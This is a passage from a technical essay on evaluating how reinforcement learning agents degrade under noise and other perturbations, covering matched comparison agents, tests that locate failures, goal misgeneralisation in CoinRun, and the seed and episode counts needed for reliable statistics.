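| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Agents trained at the mildest noise level kept the full score, so the whole drop at that level was avoidable. At the strongest level, at least 0.25 of the 0.64 drop was avoidable. The noise may have caused the rest by lowering the maximum achievable return, or a better policy might have earned it. Li's policies had only four numbers and no memory, and a policy that averaged several readings might have done better.

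These figures come from only three training seeds. I interpret them using the caption of Li's table, because the accompanying text describes 0.61 and 0.36 as results without test noise, which contradicts the table's first row.

Another of Li's tables uses a potentially misleading ratio, dividing each agent's test score by the same agent's score at its own training noise level. Agents trained at noise level 1 have the highest ratio in the table, 2.36, in the clean test. But an agent can get a high ratio by scoring badly under heavy training noise, which makes the denominator small. Li treats the rising ratios as a sign that noisy training improves agents, but only scores with a common denominator, like those from the genetic algorithm, can support that conclusion.

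### Why a matched agent is not the ceiling

The matched agent's return equals the perturbed ceiling only if training finds the best policy, and the perturbation can make that policy harder to find. Suppose one of two buttons opens a door and earns the agent a reward of 1. In clean training, the agent tries each button once and then always presses the one that worked. The perturbation swaps the buttons' effects on each press with probability 0.3, so the agent's usual button opens the door 70% of the time and the other button 30%. The clean-trained agent therefore earns 0.7 on average in the perturbed test, which is the ceiling.

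A matched agent that also presses each button only once may choose the worse one. If it breaks ties at random, it chooses the better button with probability 0.7, so its average return is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The mismatch gap is then −0.12 and the interaction is 1 + 0.58 − 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.18, although the clean-trained agent could not have avoided any of its loss. If the matched agent could press each button 25 times before choosing, it would almost always choose correctly, and the gap and the interaction would both be close to zero.

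The learning algorithm's settings can put the matched agent at a similar disadvantage. The learning rate controls how much each new experience changes the policy, and researchers often tune it in the clean environment. Under noise, a lower rate may work better because it averages over more experience. The perturbation can also hinder exploration, for example by making a robot fall before it can find a good stride.

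In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, noisy training failed on one task, balancing a double pendulum. They scored each policy by adding up its returns over a range of test noise levels. With sensor noise in the test, clean-trained agents scored 923.3 and noise-trained ones 160.8, which shows that a higher score was possible under the same noise. When the sensors were accurate and only the physics varied, the clean-trained agents scored 7013.8 and the noise-trained ones 1178.9, so the noise-trained agents had apparently never learned to balance the pendulum well.

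Training with noise can improve an agent and still leave it far below the best available policy. On the same summary measure for the walker under sensor noise, plain PPO scored 966.2 after clean training and 1455.8 after training with sensor noise, while PPO with an entropy bonus scored 2442.6 after clean training. A study that included only plain PPO would have greatly underestimated how well the walker could cope with noisy sensors.

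### The Indoor-Training Effect

The most extensive evidence on matched agents comes from *The Indoor-Training Effect*, in which Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) examined whether agents could do better in a noisy environment after training in a quiet one. The name refers to a tennis player who prepares for a windy outdoor match by practising indoors, where the strokes are easier to master.

They wrote small grid versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout and created 60 variants: 33 of PacMan, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. The variants differ in layout, in how the ghosts or the opposing paddle moves, and in the amount of added noise. The total appears to include 24 variants with no added noise: 15 of PacMan, 6 of Pong and 3 of Breakout.

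The noise changes the transition function. For each state and action, Bono and colleagues computed the probability p of every possible next state. They then replaced it with

(N × p + δ) / (N + sum of all δ),

where N is the number of states and δ is a random number drawn separately for each possible next state. The standard deviation of δ was 0.1 in the low-noise condition and 0.5 in the high-noise one, and the noise was new for each game. Some draws are negative, but probabilities can't be. If the code counts negative draws as zero, the noise redirects about 4% of the probability at the low level and 17% at the high level. At the high level, roughly one move in six would then send the game to a more or less random position.

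Most of the agents used tabular Q-learning or SARSA, which store a separate value for every combination of state and action instead of using a neural network. For each condition, Bono and colleagues trained 500 agents for 1,000 episodes and ran ten test episodes after every ten training episodes. They compared agents trained in the original game with agents trained in the noisy game, testing both in the noisy game.

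In many of these comparisons, the clean-trained agents did better than the matched ones. On one PacMan layout, they did better at both noise levels, with both learning algorithms and with two methods of exploration. Other PacMan layouts gave similar results, and in Pong and Breakout the clean-trained agents did as well as the matched ones or better. With 500 agents per condition, even a small difference is statistically clear, so the reported p-values below 0.001 don't mean the advantage was large.

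The pattern also appeared with more meaningful changes. PacMan agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. Changing the opponent's movement in Pong gave a similar but smaller advantage. The text and the figure caption differ on which Pong opponent the agents trained against, so that result needs more caution.

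Matched agents did win in other variants, and Bono and colleagues link the difference to exploration. They recorded which state-action pairs each group tried in training, such as moving left from a particular position, and measured the share that only one group had tried. This share was higher on average in the variants where the matched agents won.

Clean training is plausibly enough when the quiet game takes an agent through nearly all the situations that occur in the noisy one, because the agent can then learn their values from cleaner experience. It would learn nothing about situations that arise only with the noise.

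The correlations reported for the same link are harder to accept. Bono and colleagues define the reward gap as the clean-trained agent's return minus the matched agent's, and report that its correlation with the difference in exploration is 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. Under that definition, a positive correlation means that clean-trained agents did relatively better when exploration differed more, which contradicts the group comparison. They may have reversed the sign of the gap by mistake. They also did not control what the agents explored, so the link could have another cause, such as the layout of the game.

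The effect probably depends on limited training. In theory, tabular Q-learning finds the best policy for its training environment if it tries every action in every state often enough and its learning rate shrinks suitably. A matched agent trained this way would do at least as well, on average, as a clean-trained one. Bono and colleagues took their learning settings from earlier work and kept the learning rate fixed at 0.05. Their reward curves had levelled off by 1,000 episodes, but that can also happen when learning gets stuck before finding the best policy.

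They acknowledge that all their evidence comes from games and may not carry over to deep reinforcement learning. A supplementary experiment with DQN, which uses a neural network, gave consistent results, but only on PacMan and with 50 agents per condition. The effect is therefore well supported for small tabular games with a fixed training budget, but much less so for robots or large networks. Even so, the evidence is enough to show that a negative mismatch gap is not evidence that a clean-trained policy is robust.

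### Crossed designs from 2025 and 2026

Matched training can also produce lower scores than clean training for agents built on language models. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) tests agents that improve by revising a stored collection of skills. After three rounds of clean learning, agents scored 90.00 in the clean test and 78.75 in a test with noisy evidence. Agents that learned with the same noisy evidence scored 70.00 in the noisy test, which is 8.75 points lower than the clean-trained agents (a mismatch gap of −8.75). For another kind of noise, the gap was −6.25.

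The agents' scores before any learning make a better comparison. In the two noisy tests, the cleanly trained agents scored 6.25 and 3.75 points lower than they had before learning, although learning had raised their clean score from 79.58 to 90.00. Part of the loss under noise was therefore avoidable, unless the differences are due to chance. A comparison with only the matched agents would have missed this. In one comparison, more clean learning also increased the drop. Between one round and three, the clean score rose from 85.00 to 90.00 while the score under one kind of noise fell from 76.25 to 73.75.

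Perturbed training doesn't always work this badly for language-model agents. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports gains in both noisy and clean tests. The outcome depends on the learning method, so when a matched agent fails, the failure is mainly evidence about the method used to train it.

A crossed design also needs the same perturbation in every perturbed cell. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes experiments with observation noise only in training, only in testing, and in both. The noise scale was 0.05 in the training-only condition and 0.02 in the test-only condition. The proposed method kept its advantage in completing the task in the training-only condition but lost it in the test-only condition. Because the noise scales differed, the difference in results can't be attributed to the stage at which the noise occurred.

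### Perturbed data without perturbed experience

In offline reinforcement learning, agents learn only from recorded data and never act in the environment during training. An experimenter might try to make a matched agent by adding the perturbation to the recordings. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* with three simulated legged robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant.

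The perturbation multiplied each motor command by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 that stayed fixed for the whole episode. The random test drew these factors by chance, while the adversarial test searched for the factors that most reduced the robot's return. Ayabe and colleagues also made random and adversarial changes to the actions in recordings of expert policies, then trained new agents on the altered recordings. The returns below are averages over three offline learning algorithms.

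| Robot and training data | Clean test | Random test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, original | 2533 | 1624 | 376 |
| Hopper, randomly altered | 2525 | 1619 | 444 |
| Hopper, adversarially altered | 454 | 523 | 333 |
| HalfCheetah, original | 10814 | 7756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah, randomly altered | 8687 | 6260 | 437 |
| HalfCheetah, adversarially altered | 857 | 1805 | 21 |
| Ant, original | 4467 | 4008 | 1689 |
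| Ant, randomly altered | 4438 | 3982 | 2036 |
| Ant, adversarially altered | 1069 | 1459 | 233 |

Randomly altered data made little consistent difference to robustness, and adversarially altered data did severe damage in nearly every test. Ayabe and colleagues conclude that altering the actions alone does not make these methods more robust.

They attribute the failure to the recordings. The altered data contained new actions but kept the rewards and next states that had followed the old ones, so an agent could not learn from it what a weakened motor does or how to compensate for it.

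The alteration may even teach an agent to do the opposite of compensating. Suppose an expert uses a torque of 1 and the perturbation reduces the recorded value by 30%. The altered recording then shows a torque of 0.7 followed by the result of a torque of 1. An agent that copies the recording commands 0.7, and if the test weakens the motor in the same way, the robot applies only 0.49. To apply the expert's torque, the agent would have to command about 1.43, if the motor's limit allowed it. In the clean test, the agent applies 0.7 instead of the expert's 1. This would explain why agents trained on adversarially altered data did so badly even without a perturbation.

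None of these agents is therefore a true matched agent. Training one would require recordings of a robot acting with the altered motors, preferably including actions that compensated for the alteration. The low score here is almost no evidence of the best score achievable under the perturbation.

HalfCheetah also shows that the interaction can be misleading. For the original and adversarially altered data in the clean and adversarial tests, it is 10814 + 21 − 595 − 857 = 9383. Agents trained on the altered data did worse than those trained on the original data in both tests, so this large value is not evidence that matching the training to the test helped. It is large because the agents trained on altered data already had such low returns in the clean test that their returns could not fall much further in the adversarial test.

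Changing the original recordings also improved robustness. When Ayabe and colleagues trained HalfCheetah agents on recordings of a less skilled policy instead of an expert, the average clean return fell from 10814 to 5536, but the adversarial return rose from 595 to 3281. They attribute the improvement to the wider range of states and actions in those recordings. The adversary searched for different factors against each policy, so 3281 is not a lower bound on the ceiling in the exact environment where the expert-trained agents scored 595. Running both groups with both sets of factors would provide one.

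### Training a useful comparison agent

An agent's score under the perturbation gives a lower limit on the perturbed ceiling however the agent was trained, provided it uses the same observations and actions as the policy under test, and a memory only if the ceiling allows one. The experimenter can therefore try several kinds of training and use the best result. One sensible candidate is a copy of the clean-trained policy that continues to learn under the perturbation. It has already learned the task, so it avoids much of the difficulty of learning from scratch in a noisy environment. If further training lowers its score, the experimenter can keep the starting version, so the lower limit never falls below the clean-trained agent's own score.

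Other candidates can train on a mixture, or on a perturbation that grows gradually from mild to full strength. The experimenter should tune their learning settings under the perturbation, because the purpose is to find out what is achievable, and should then run the best candidate on new test episodes.

If a study claims that perturbed training produces better agents than clean training, it needs to give both groups the same amount of experience and tune them with equal effort. If an agent trained in the clean environment then continues learning under the perturbation, it should be compared with a copy that continues in the clean environment for the same number of steps. Otherwise, the extra training alone could explain any improvement.

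The experimenter should also plot the matched agent's test score against the amount of training. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the mismatch gap will probably grow with more training. If the score has levelled off below the clean-trained agent's, as it did for many of the agents in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, more training with the same settings may not help. The experimenter should then change the settings or the starting policy before drawing conclusions about the ceiling.

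## Finding where in the agent's behaviour the failure arises

Comparison agents can show that a better policy was possible, but not what the frozen policy did wrong. A walking robot with a noisy sensor might misread the angle of its knee, read the angle well enough but respond badly after a stumble, or walk well but to the wrong place. To tell these failures apart, an experimenter can keep the policy frozen and change one link at a time in the loop from observation to action to the next state.

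### Replaying recorded observations

The experimenter runs the policy in the clean environment and saves every observation. They then perturb each saved observation, feed it to the policy and count how often the chosen action changes. During this replay, the policy's actions don't affect what it observes next, so errors can't compound. The count therefore estimates how often the perturbation would cause a first error in an otherwise normal run.

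A policy that samples its actions will sometimes choose differently on two passes through the same clean recording, so the experimenter needs to measure how often this happens for comparison. Motor torques nearly always change a little, so it makes more sense to report the size of the change than how often they change. A policy with a memory should receive the whole perturbed recording in order.

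The count becomes useful when the experimenter compares it with the drop in performance in a full perturbed run. If many actions change and the drop is large, first errors alone may explain the loss. If few actions change but the drop is large, each error either does a lot of damage itself or leads to others. If many actions change but the drop is small, most of the changes were harmless or the policy corrected them.

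Suppose a perturbation makes a robot take a wrong action on 1% of the steps when it is on course. A wrong action puts it off course, and at each later step it gets back with probability r. Over a long run, it spends 0.01/(0.01 + r) of its time off course, which is 2% if r is 0.5 but 50% if r is 0.01. Two robots with these values of r would have the same counts on the recording.

*FlowScope* compared two surgical-robot policies, one trained from scratch and one pretrained on surgical video. Each of 400 recorded images was altered in 12 ways, including blur, noise, changed brightness and a square that hid 15% of the view. These changes had almost the same small effect on both policies. On the real robot, the policy trained from scratch picked up a needle within three attempts in 54% of 50 trials, and the pretrained policy did so in 90%. The robot trials had no added perturbation, so they don't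 show that the 12 image changes would have hurt one policy more than the other in a full run.

A small change in the actions can also mean that the policy makes little use of the images, since the actions of a policy that ignored the camera would not change at all. A third policy in the same experiments, pretrained on recorded instrument movements, also had an error increase of only 0.19 mm under the image changes. It directed 21.3% of its image-processing attention to the robot's own position readings, compared with about 8% for the other two, though attention is an imperfect measure of what a network relies on.

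Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVL-JEPA*, found better agreement between the two kinds of test. Their agents plan by predicting the effects of candidate action sequences. From each of 100 saved simulator states, a model ranked the same 12 sequences by how much it predicted each would change the scene, first from a clean image and then from noisy ones. On PushT, a block-pushing task, an ordinary model kept the same top-ranked sequence in 45.3% of comparisons, and a model trained to resist mild noise kept it in 93.0%. Both models succeeded in 96.0% of full runs without noise. With noise twice as strong as in the ranking test, the ordinary model succeeded in 15.3% of runs and the noise-trained model in 81.5%.

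The ranking test predicted which model would do better, but not by how much. On TwoRoom, a navigation task, the ordinary model kept its top choice in 58% of comparisons, only a little more often than on PushT, yet it succeeded in 65.7% of the noisy runs. A changed choice presumably does less harm when the agent can still correct its path.

This test works only for perturbations of the observations. Making the floor slippery doesn't change the recorded observations, so the count of changed actions is zero no matter what the robot would do on that floor.

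### Restoring the clean environment partway through

To measure recovery, the experimenter saves the simulator's state at some step and runs two copies from it. One runs in the clean environment throughout, while the other runs under the perturbation for k steps and then returns to the clean environment without resetting the robot. The difference in reward after those k steps is the perturbation's lasting effect. The experimenter repeats this for several values of k and several starting points, since a push does more damage in mid-stride than when both feet are on the ground.

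The two robots with identical recorded counts would give very different results here. If each is off course when the clean environment returns and keeps its earlier recovery rate, the first has a 0.1% chance of still being off course ten steps later, and the second has a 90% chance.

If the policy recovers quickly after every short perturbation but does badly when the perturbation lasts, the harm comes from the perturbation still being present. If a few perturbed steps ruin the rest of the episode, either this policy cannot recover from the state it reached or no policy could, for instance because a robot has knocked its target off the table and out of reach. The experimenter can check which by letting a different controller take over from the same state.

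The needle trials provide a version of this measurement without a perturbation, because the policies could try again after missing. The policy trained from scratch missed on its first attempt in 39 trials and recovered in 16 of them. The one pretrained on surgical video recovered in 18 of 23. π0.5, a large general-purpose robot policy, succeeded on its first attempt more often than the policy trained from scratch (42% against 22%), but it recovered in none of the 29 trials where it missed. A policy that cannot recover from its own misses is unlikely to do better with misses that a perturbation causes.

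The experimenter can also do the reverse, leaving the perturbation on and moving the agent back to a state from the clean run. If performance recovers for a while and then declines again, the policy works under the perturbation in familiar states but drifts out of them.

### Repairing the input

Another test corrects the perturbed environment's observations before they reach the frozen policy. For Korkmaz's brightness change in James Bond, the correction would subtract 20 from each pixel value and divide the result by 0.9. If the score recovers, the policy's decision rule was intact and the failure was in how it processed the input.

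If a perturbation affects only the observations, inverting it exactly must restore the score, because the network then receives the same input as in the clean test. If the score doesn't recover, that suggests an error in the code. The experimenter can learn more by repairing only part of the input, such as one camera out of two or the joint angles but not the speeds, to see which part caused the loss. Correcting the observations is also more informative when the perturbation has a physical effect as well. For example, a heavy payload might tilt an arm's camera and also slow the arm down. If correcting the image recovers 30 of 40 lost points, the tilted view accounts for most of the damage, and the agent would have to move differently to recover the remaining 10.

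Random noise has no exact inverse, so the experimenter has to use a denoiser, a filter that estimates the clean observation from the noisy ones. If the score rises, the noisy observations still contained enough information for the higher score, and the frozen policy could use it without further training. If the score stays low, the information may be gone, the denoiser may be poor, or its output may differ from the observations the policy was trained on. To test for the last problem, the experimenter can run the denoiser on clean observations and check whether the score drops.

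Giving the policy the simulator's true state instead of its sensor readings would show how much of the loss came through the sensors, but not how much of it a policy could have avoided using the same sensors.

### Withheld images, faster updates and retries

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated arms carry out household tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer, applies related interventions to large robot policies. Twenty of its perturbations begin mid-run, such as the camera moving or the arm dropping what it is carrying. These lowered success by an average of 26.5 percentage points across 17 policies. The experimenters then investigated the cause of the drop in five of the policies.

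In one intervention, the policy kept receiving the last image from before the change instead of live ones. The benchmark calls this "freeze", but the word refers to the images. The weights are fixed in every condition. The old image stayed in place for one-eighth of the length of a normal run, and the experimenters also withheld images in runs with no other change, which provides the necessary control. In another intervention, the robot replayed actions from an unperturbed run. These are the success rates for π0.5, which succeeded in 93.3% of ordinary clean runs:

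| Change during the run | Live images | Images withheld | Images withheld, no other change | Clean actions replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moves | 16.3% | 38.8% | 85.6% | 98.8% |
| Camera cuts out, then returns | 65.8% | 83.8% | 85.6% | 99.4% |
| Target object moves | 50.4% | 41.3% | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| Arm drops the object | 65.3% | 19.4% | 88.1% | 0.0% |

When the camera moves, the replayed actions still succeed 98.8% of the time, so nothing is physically blocking the arm. The failure comes from the policy's response to the new view. The policy even does better with an out-of-date image than with a current one from an unfamiliar angle. The replay follows a known solution, so its success rate is not a fair ceiling for a policy that has to work from images.

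The experiment in which the camera cuts out and returns combines a restoration test with an input repair. Although π0.5 got its normal view back, its success rate was still 27.5 points below the clean rate. Holding the last good image during the outage raised the rate to 83.8%, nearly the same as when images were withheld and nothing else changed. Most of the damage to π0.5 therefore came from what the camera delivered during the outage, and a simple filter that held the last good image could have prevented it. The effect varied widely between policies. With live images, the same fault lowered FastWAM from 97.8% to 89.7% and Anchor-Align from 91.3% to 39.2%. Holding the last good image brought Anchor-Align back only to 57.5%, compared with 74.4% in its control runs.

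Replaying the old actions fails completely when an object moves or falls, because the arm has to do something new. With live images, π0.5 recovered from a drop in about two-thirds of runs, compared with a fifth when it could not see where the object had landed, so it was clearly using the new images.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* summarises these results with a "feedback gain", the benefit of live images under the perturbation minus their benefit in clean runs. This measure is an interaction and has the same weakness as the one for HalfCheetah. When the target moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of runs with live images and 0.0% without them, a benefit of 5.4 points, compared with 51.5 points in clean runs. The gain is therefore −46.1. Because the policy succeeded in only 5.4% of perturbed runs even with live images, removing them could lower the score by at most 5.4 points, so the negative gain doesn't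 show that the policy failed to use its images.

A policy might also fail because it takes in new images too rarely. These policies predict a block of actions at a time, and π0.5 predicts ten. If the robot executes all ten before it takes another image, its plan may be out of date by the end. The experimenters varied the share of each block that the robot executed between images, under five kinds of change to the scene. Average success was 21.6% when it executed the whole block, 24.1% for half and 19.2% for an eighth. More frequent images helped FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, while Anchor-Align did better when it executed more of each block. Slow updates may limit some policies, but they can't explain most of these failures.

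The experimenters tried three ways to help the policies recover:

- **Replaying clean actions** lowered average success by 16.8 to 40.8 points, depending on the policy. The average conceals the split in the table, where replay nearly always works after a camera fault and never works after the object has moved.
- **Returning the robot to its earlier pose** changed average success by between −0.4 and +2.5 points for four policies, so an awkward arm position was probably not their main problem. For OpenVLA-OFT it cost 31.6 points.
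- **Pausing** raised average success by 18.9 to 28.1 points for the same four policies and lowered it by 15.7 for OpenVLA-OFT.

With a pause, π0.5 scored exactly 93.1% under eight perturbations, from camera motion to repeated commands, although its scores without the pause ranged from 16.3% to 92.1%. The other policies also have identical scores across perturbations. Perhaps the faults had ended, or never took effect, by the time the robot moved again. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not explain the identical scores, and until someone does, the gains from pausing are weak evidence that the policies can recover.

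### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can read its observations correctly and keep all its skills but still score badly because it pursues the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to a random accessible place at test time, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

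In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes them. Formally, an agent misgeneralises if it acts as though maximising some other reward in both the training and test environments, and this behaviour also maximises the true reward in training but not at test. The agent's behaviour was consistent across training seeds, so comparing seeds would not have revealed the problem.

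The return doesn't show where the agent fails, because an agent that dies at the first obstacle and one that runs past the coin both get a return of zero. The experimenter has to record separately how often the agent dies or gets stuck, how often it reaches the end without the coin, and how often it gets the coin.

An agent heading right will sometimes run into the coin by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with the coin on the right and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could come from its skill at avoiding monsters. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues used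 a more exact baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often than that baseline implied, so it may not have ignored the coin entirely.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent that got the coin in 71.70% of the levels. It had explored some of the altered levels without reward, received one piece of human feedback about which goal was right, and then trained further. This agent was not a frozen policy, but its result shows that at least 12 percentage points of the standard agent's loss were avoidable.

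A recorded-trajectory test would give false reassurance about the CoinRun agent. If the experimenter moved the coin in the saved images, the agent would probably keep pressing right, so few actions would change. The agent fails because its actions stay the same when they should change. Repairing the input wouldn't help, because the images are already accurate.

To find where the wrong goal came from, Langosco and colleagues retrained the agent with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. When just 2% of the levels were changed this way, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped more. The game, network and learning algorithm were the same, so the network could represent the right goal and the algorithm could find it. The wrong goal came from the original training levels, which gave the agent no incentive to learn the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization*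 (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

More variety doesn't always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear in a small region around the corner, the agent kept using the corner as its guide until the region was quite large. The wrong kind of variety doesn't help at all. The CoinRun agent trained on a wide range of levels that varied in everything except the position of the coin.

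Recent robot policies make similar errors. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, policies trained to pick up a can of soup still reached for its usual place after someone had moved the can. They made the same grasping motion when the can was missing, and nearly the same movements when the instruction was meaningless text. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that these examples don't establish memorisation as the cause. Following Langosco and colleagues, an experimenter could test for memorisation by moving the can in a small share of the training demonstrations and checking whether the error goes away.

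### When an intervention misleads

An intervention can create inputs that are as unfamiliar as the perturbation. Withholding images for an eighth of a run, with no other change, cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97.1% to about 48% in most of the control runs. Its low scores with withheld images are therefore weak evidence of how it handles a moved camera. It also scored 48.8% when the robot replayed clean actions after a camera fault, while the other four policies scored 90% to 100%. Replay needs no decisions from the policy, so the problem probably lay in how the interventions ran with this policy. Every intervention needs a control run in the clean environment, and if the control does badly, the experimenter should fix the intervention before interpreting anything else.

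Restoring the clean environment has a similar problem when the policy has a memory. Training may not have included a sudden return to normal, and the perturbed observations stay in the policy's memory after the perturbation ends.

Several links can also fail together. π0.5 succeeded in 76.9% of runs when the object's destination moved, and in 65.3% when it dropped the object. If the two caused failures independently, it would succeed in about 50% of runs with both, but it succeeded in 22.9%. Repairing one link may then recover very little. Suppose an agent's score falls from 90 to 10 because its camera is blurred and its motors are weak, and either fault alone would make it fail. Correcting the image might raise the score to 12 and correcting the motors to 15, while correcting both returns it to 90. An experimenter who tried only single repairs would conclude that neither fault mattered much,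 so experimenters should also test repairs in combination.

A collapse under combined changes can also be caused by the task rather than the policy. When *LIBERO-Pro2.0* combined a tighter fit between object and container with a change of colour, all five policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9%, although none had scored below 69% under either change alone. A policy that always succeeded at one task in eight and failed the rest would score 12.5%, so the combination may have made the other seven tasks impossible. Before looking for the fault in the policy, the experimenter should find some controller that can still do the task.

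## Seeds, episodes and measures of degradation

Every drop, gap and interaction in these comparisons is a difference between averages, and each average comes from a limited number of runs. The number of runs needed depends on whether the claim is about one agent or about the method that trained it. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann et al., 2023) compares an agent to a single laboratory rat, and a training algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies. Running one rat through a maze a thousand times gives a precise result for that rat but very little information about other rats of its subspecies.

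A company that wants to know how its released robot controller performs on a slippery floor needs to run that controller for many episodes, while a researcher who claims that PPO produces controllers that slip needs to train controllers with many different seeds.

### How many seeds and how many episodes

Suppose an experimenter trains S policies from different seeds and tests each one for E episodes. The variance of the overall mean score is

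(seed variance)/S + (episode variance)/(S × E).

The seed variance describes how much the policies' true average scores differ, and the episode variance how much one policy's return changes from episode to episode. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the mean. With a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds and 30 across episodes, the results are:

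| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Variance from seeds | Variance from episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 9 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 5 | 2.25 | 2.7 |

The first row has the same numbers of seeds and episodes as RobustRLlib. Running ten times as many episodes with the same five policies barely reduces the error, because extra episodes give no information about how a sixth policy would have scored. Adding fifteen seeds halves the error, but each one requires a full training run.

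For a claim about one released agent, the seed variance does not contribute, and the standard error is 30/√E, or 6.7 points with 20 episodes and 2.1 with 200.

A 95% confidence interval must be wider when there are few seeds, because the experimenter also estimates the variance from those seeds. The usual multiplier, from Student's t-distribution, is 2.78 for five seeds and 2.09 for 20. With these multipliers, the interval extends about 15 points either side of the mean in the table's first row and about 5.6 points in the last.

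*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found similar gains from extra seeds. Averaged over its tasks, the half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The paper reports little benefit beyond five seeds on most tasks, but an uncertainty of 22% is large when the drop is perhaps a third of the score.

Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and warn that even 30 can be too few if the scores are heavily skewed. On PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, about 5% of their DQN runs scored very badly. A set of ten runs will include none of these failures about 60% of the time, and the experimenter will then get a narrow interval around a mean that is too high.

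Perturbed tests may need more seeds than clean ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers whose scores varied far more between seeds on pixelated images than on clean ones. A pilot study on clean images would therefore have badly underestimated the number of seeds needed for the pixelated ones.

The choice of test conditions adds another source of variation. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) trained two kinds of agent to pick up a ball in small grid worlds, using the same 30 seeds for both, and then tested the frozen weights repeatedly on a fixed set of maps. About ten shared seeds were enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success. If the claim extends to new maps, the variance of each agent's score gains another term, the map variance divided by the number of maps, which extra seeds cannot reduce. The same problem applies to randomly drawn perturbations.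 If every policy is tested on the same ten friction values, the results can be precise for those values but predict performance at other values poorly.

### Pairing the clean and perturbed tests

The frozen-policy design tests the same policies in both conditions. The experimenter can also start each clean episode and its perturbed partner from the same state, and use the same random numbers for the wind, the sensor errors and any sampled actions. The drop in score is then the average difference within pairs. A difficult starting position lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels out.

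Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that with n pairs, the variance of the average difference is lower than with independent runs by 2/n times the covariance between the paired scores. Pairing therefore reduces the variance when the scores tend to rise and fall together, has no effect when they are uncorrelated, and increases the variance when one tends to rise as the other falls.

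For example, suppose the policies' average scores have a standard deviation of 10 in each test and a correlation of 0.8 between tests. Episode scores for a given policy have a standard deviation of 30 and, when paired, a correlation of 0.5. The drop then has a variance of 100 + 100 − 160 = 40 across policies and 900 + 900 − 900 = 900 across episode pairs. With five policies and 20 pairs each, the standard error of the drop is √(40/5 + 900/100) = 4.1 points. With different policies and unrelated episodes in the two tests, the standard error would be 7.6 points.

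Sharma tested pairing in a simulated economy, where each seed also controlled how the agents learned. The simulations compared government policies with and without a universal basic income across 22 seeds, and most of the paired outcomes had correlations above 0.9. In one comparison, the estimated effect on wealth inequality was −0.039. The paired interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while an unpaired analysis gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Pairing may help less in other systems. In the tests by D'Amour and colleagues, a classifier's clean accuracy poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted images, so pairing by classifier would have done little to narrow the interval.

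Pairing episodes becomes less effective once the two runs diverge. After the walker slips on the perturbed floor, its position differs from that of the walker in the paired run, so the same gust of wind may steady one and topple the other. In a long episode, most of the return may come after the runs diverge.

Some loss of pairing is a software problem that the experimenter can fix. Many programs take all their random numbers from one stream. If the perturbed run uses an extra number for sensor noise, its later events no longer get the same numbers as the matching events in the clean run. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) avoids this by calculating each event's random number from a label for that event, so a gust at step 40, for example, is the same in both runs whatever happened earlier. Separate streams for the agent, the environment and the perturbation are a simpler partial solution.

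Shared random numbers don't always reduce variance. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which applies event labels to the training of language-model agents, gives a counterexample. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out that fixing the seed may not control every source of randomness, because some calculations on graphics processors vary between runs. An interval calculated from the paired differences accounts for whatever correlation remains.

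### An interval for the drop

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. For a claim about a training method, the experimenter draws policies first and episodes second:

1. For each policy and each episode pair, subtract the perturbed return from the clean return.
2. Draw S policies at random with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
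3. For each drawn policy, draw E of its episode pairs, again with replacement.
4. Average all the differences to get one simulated drop.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

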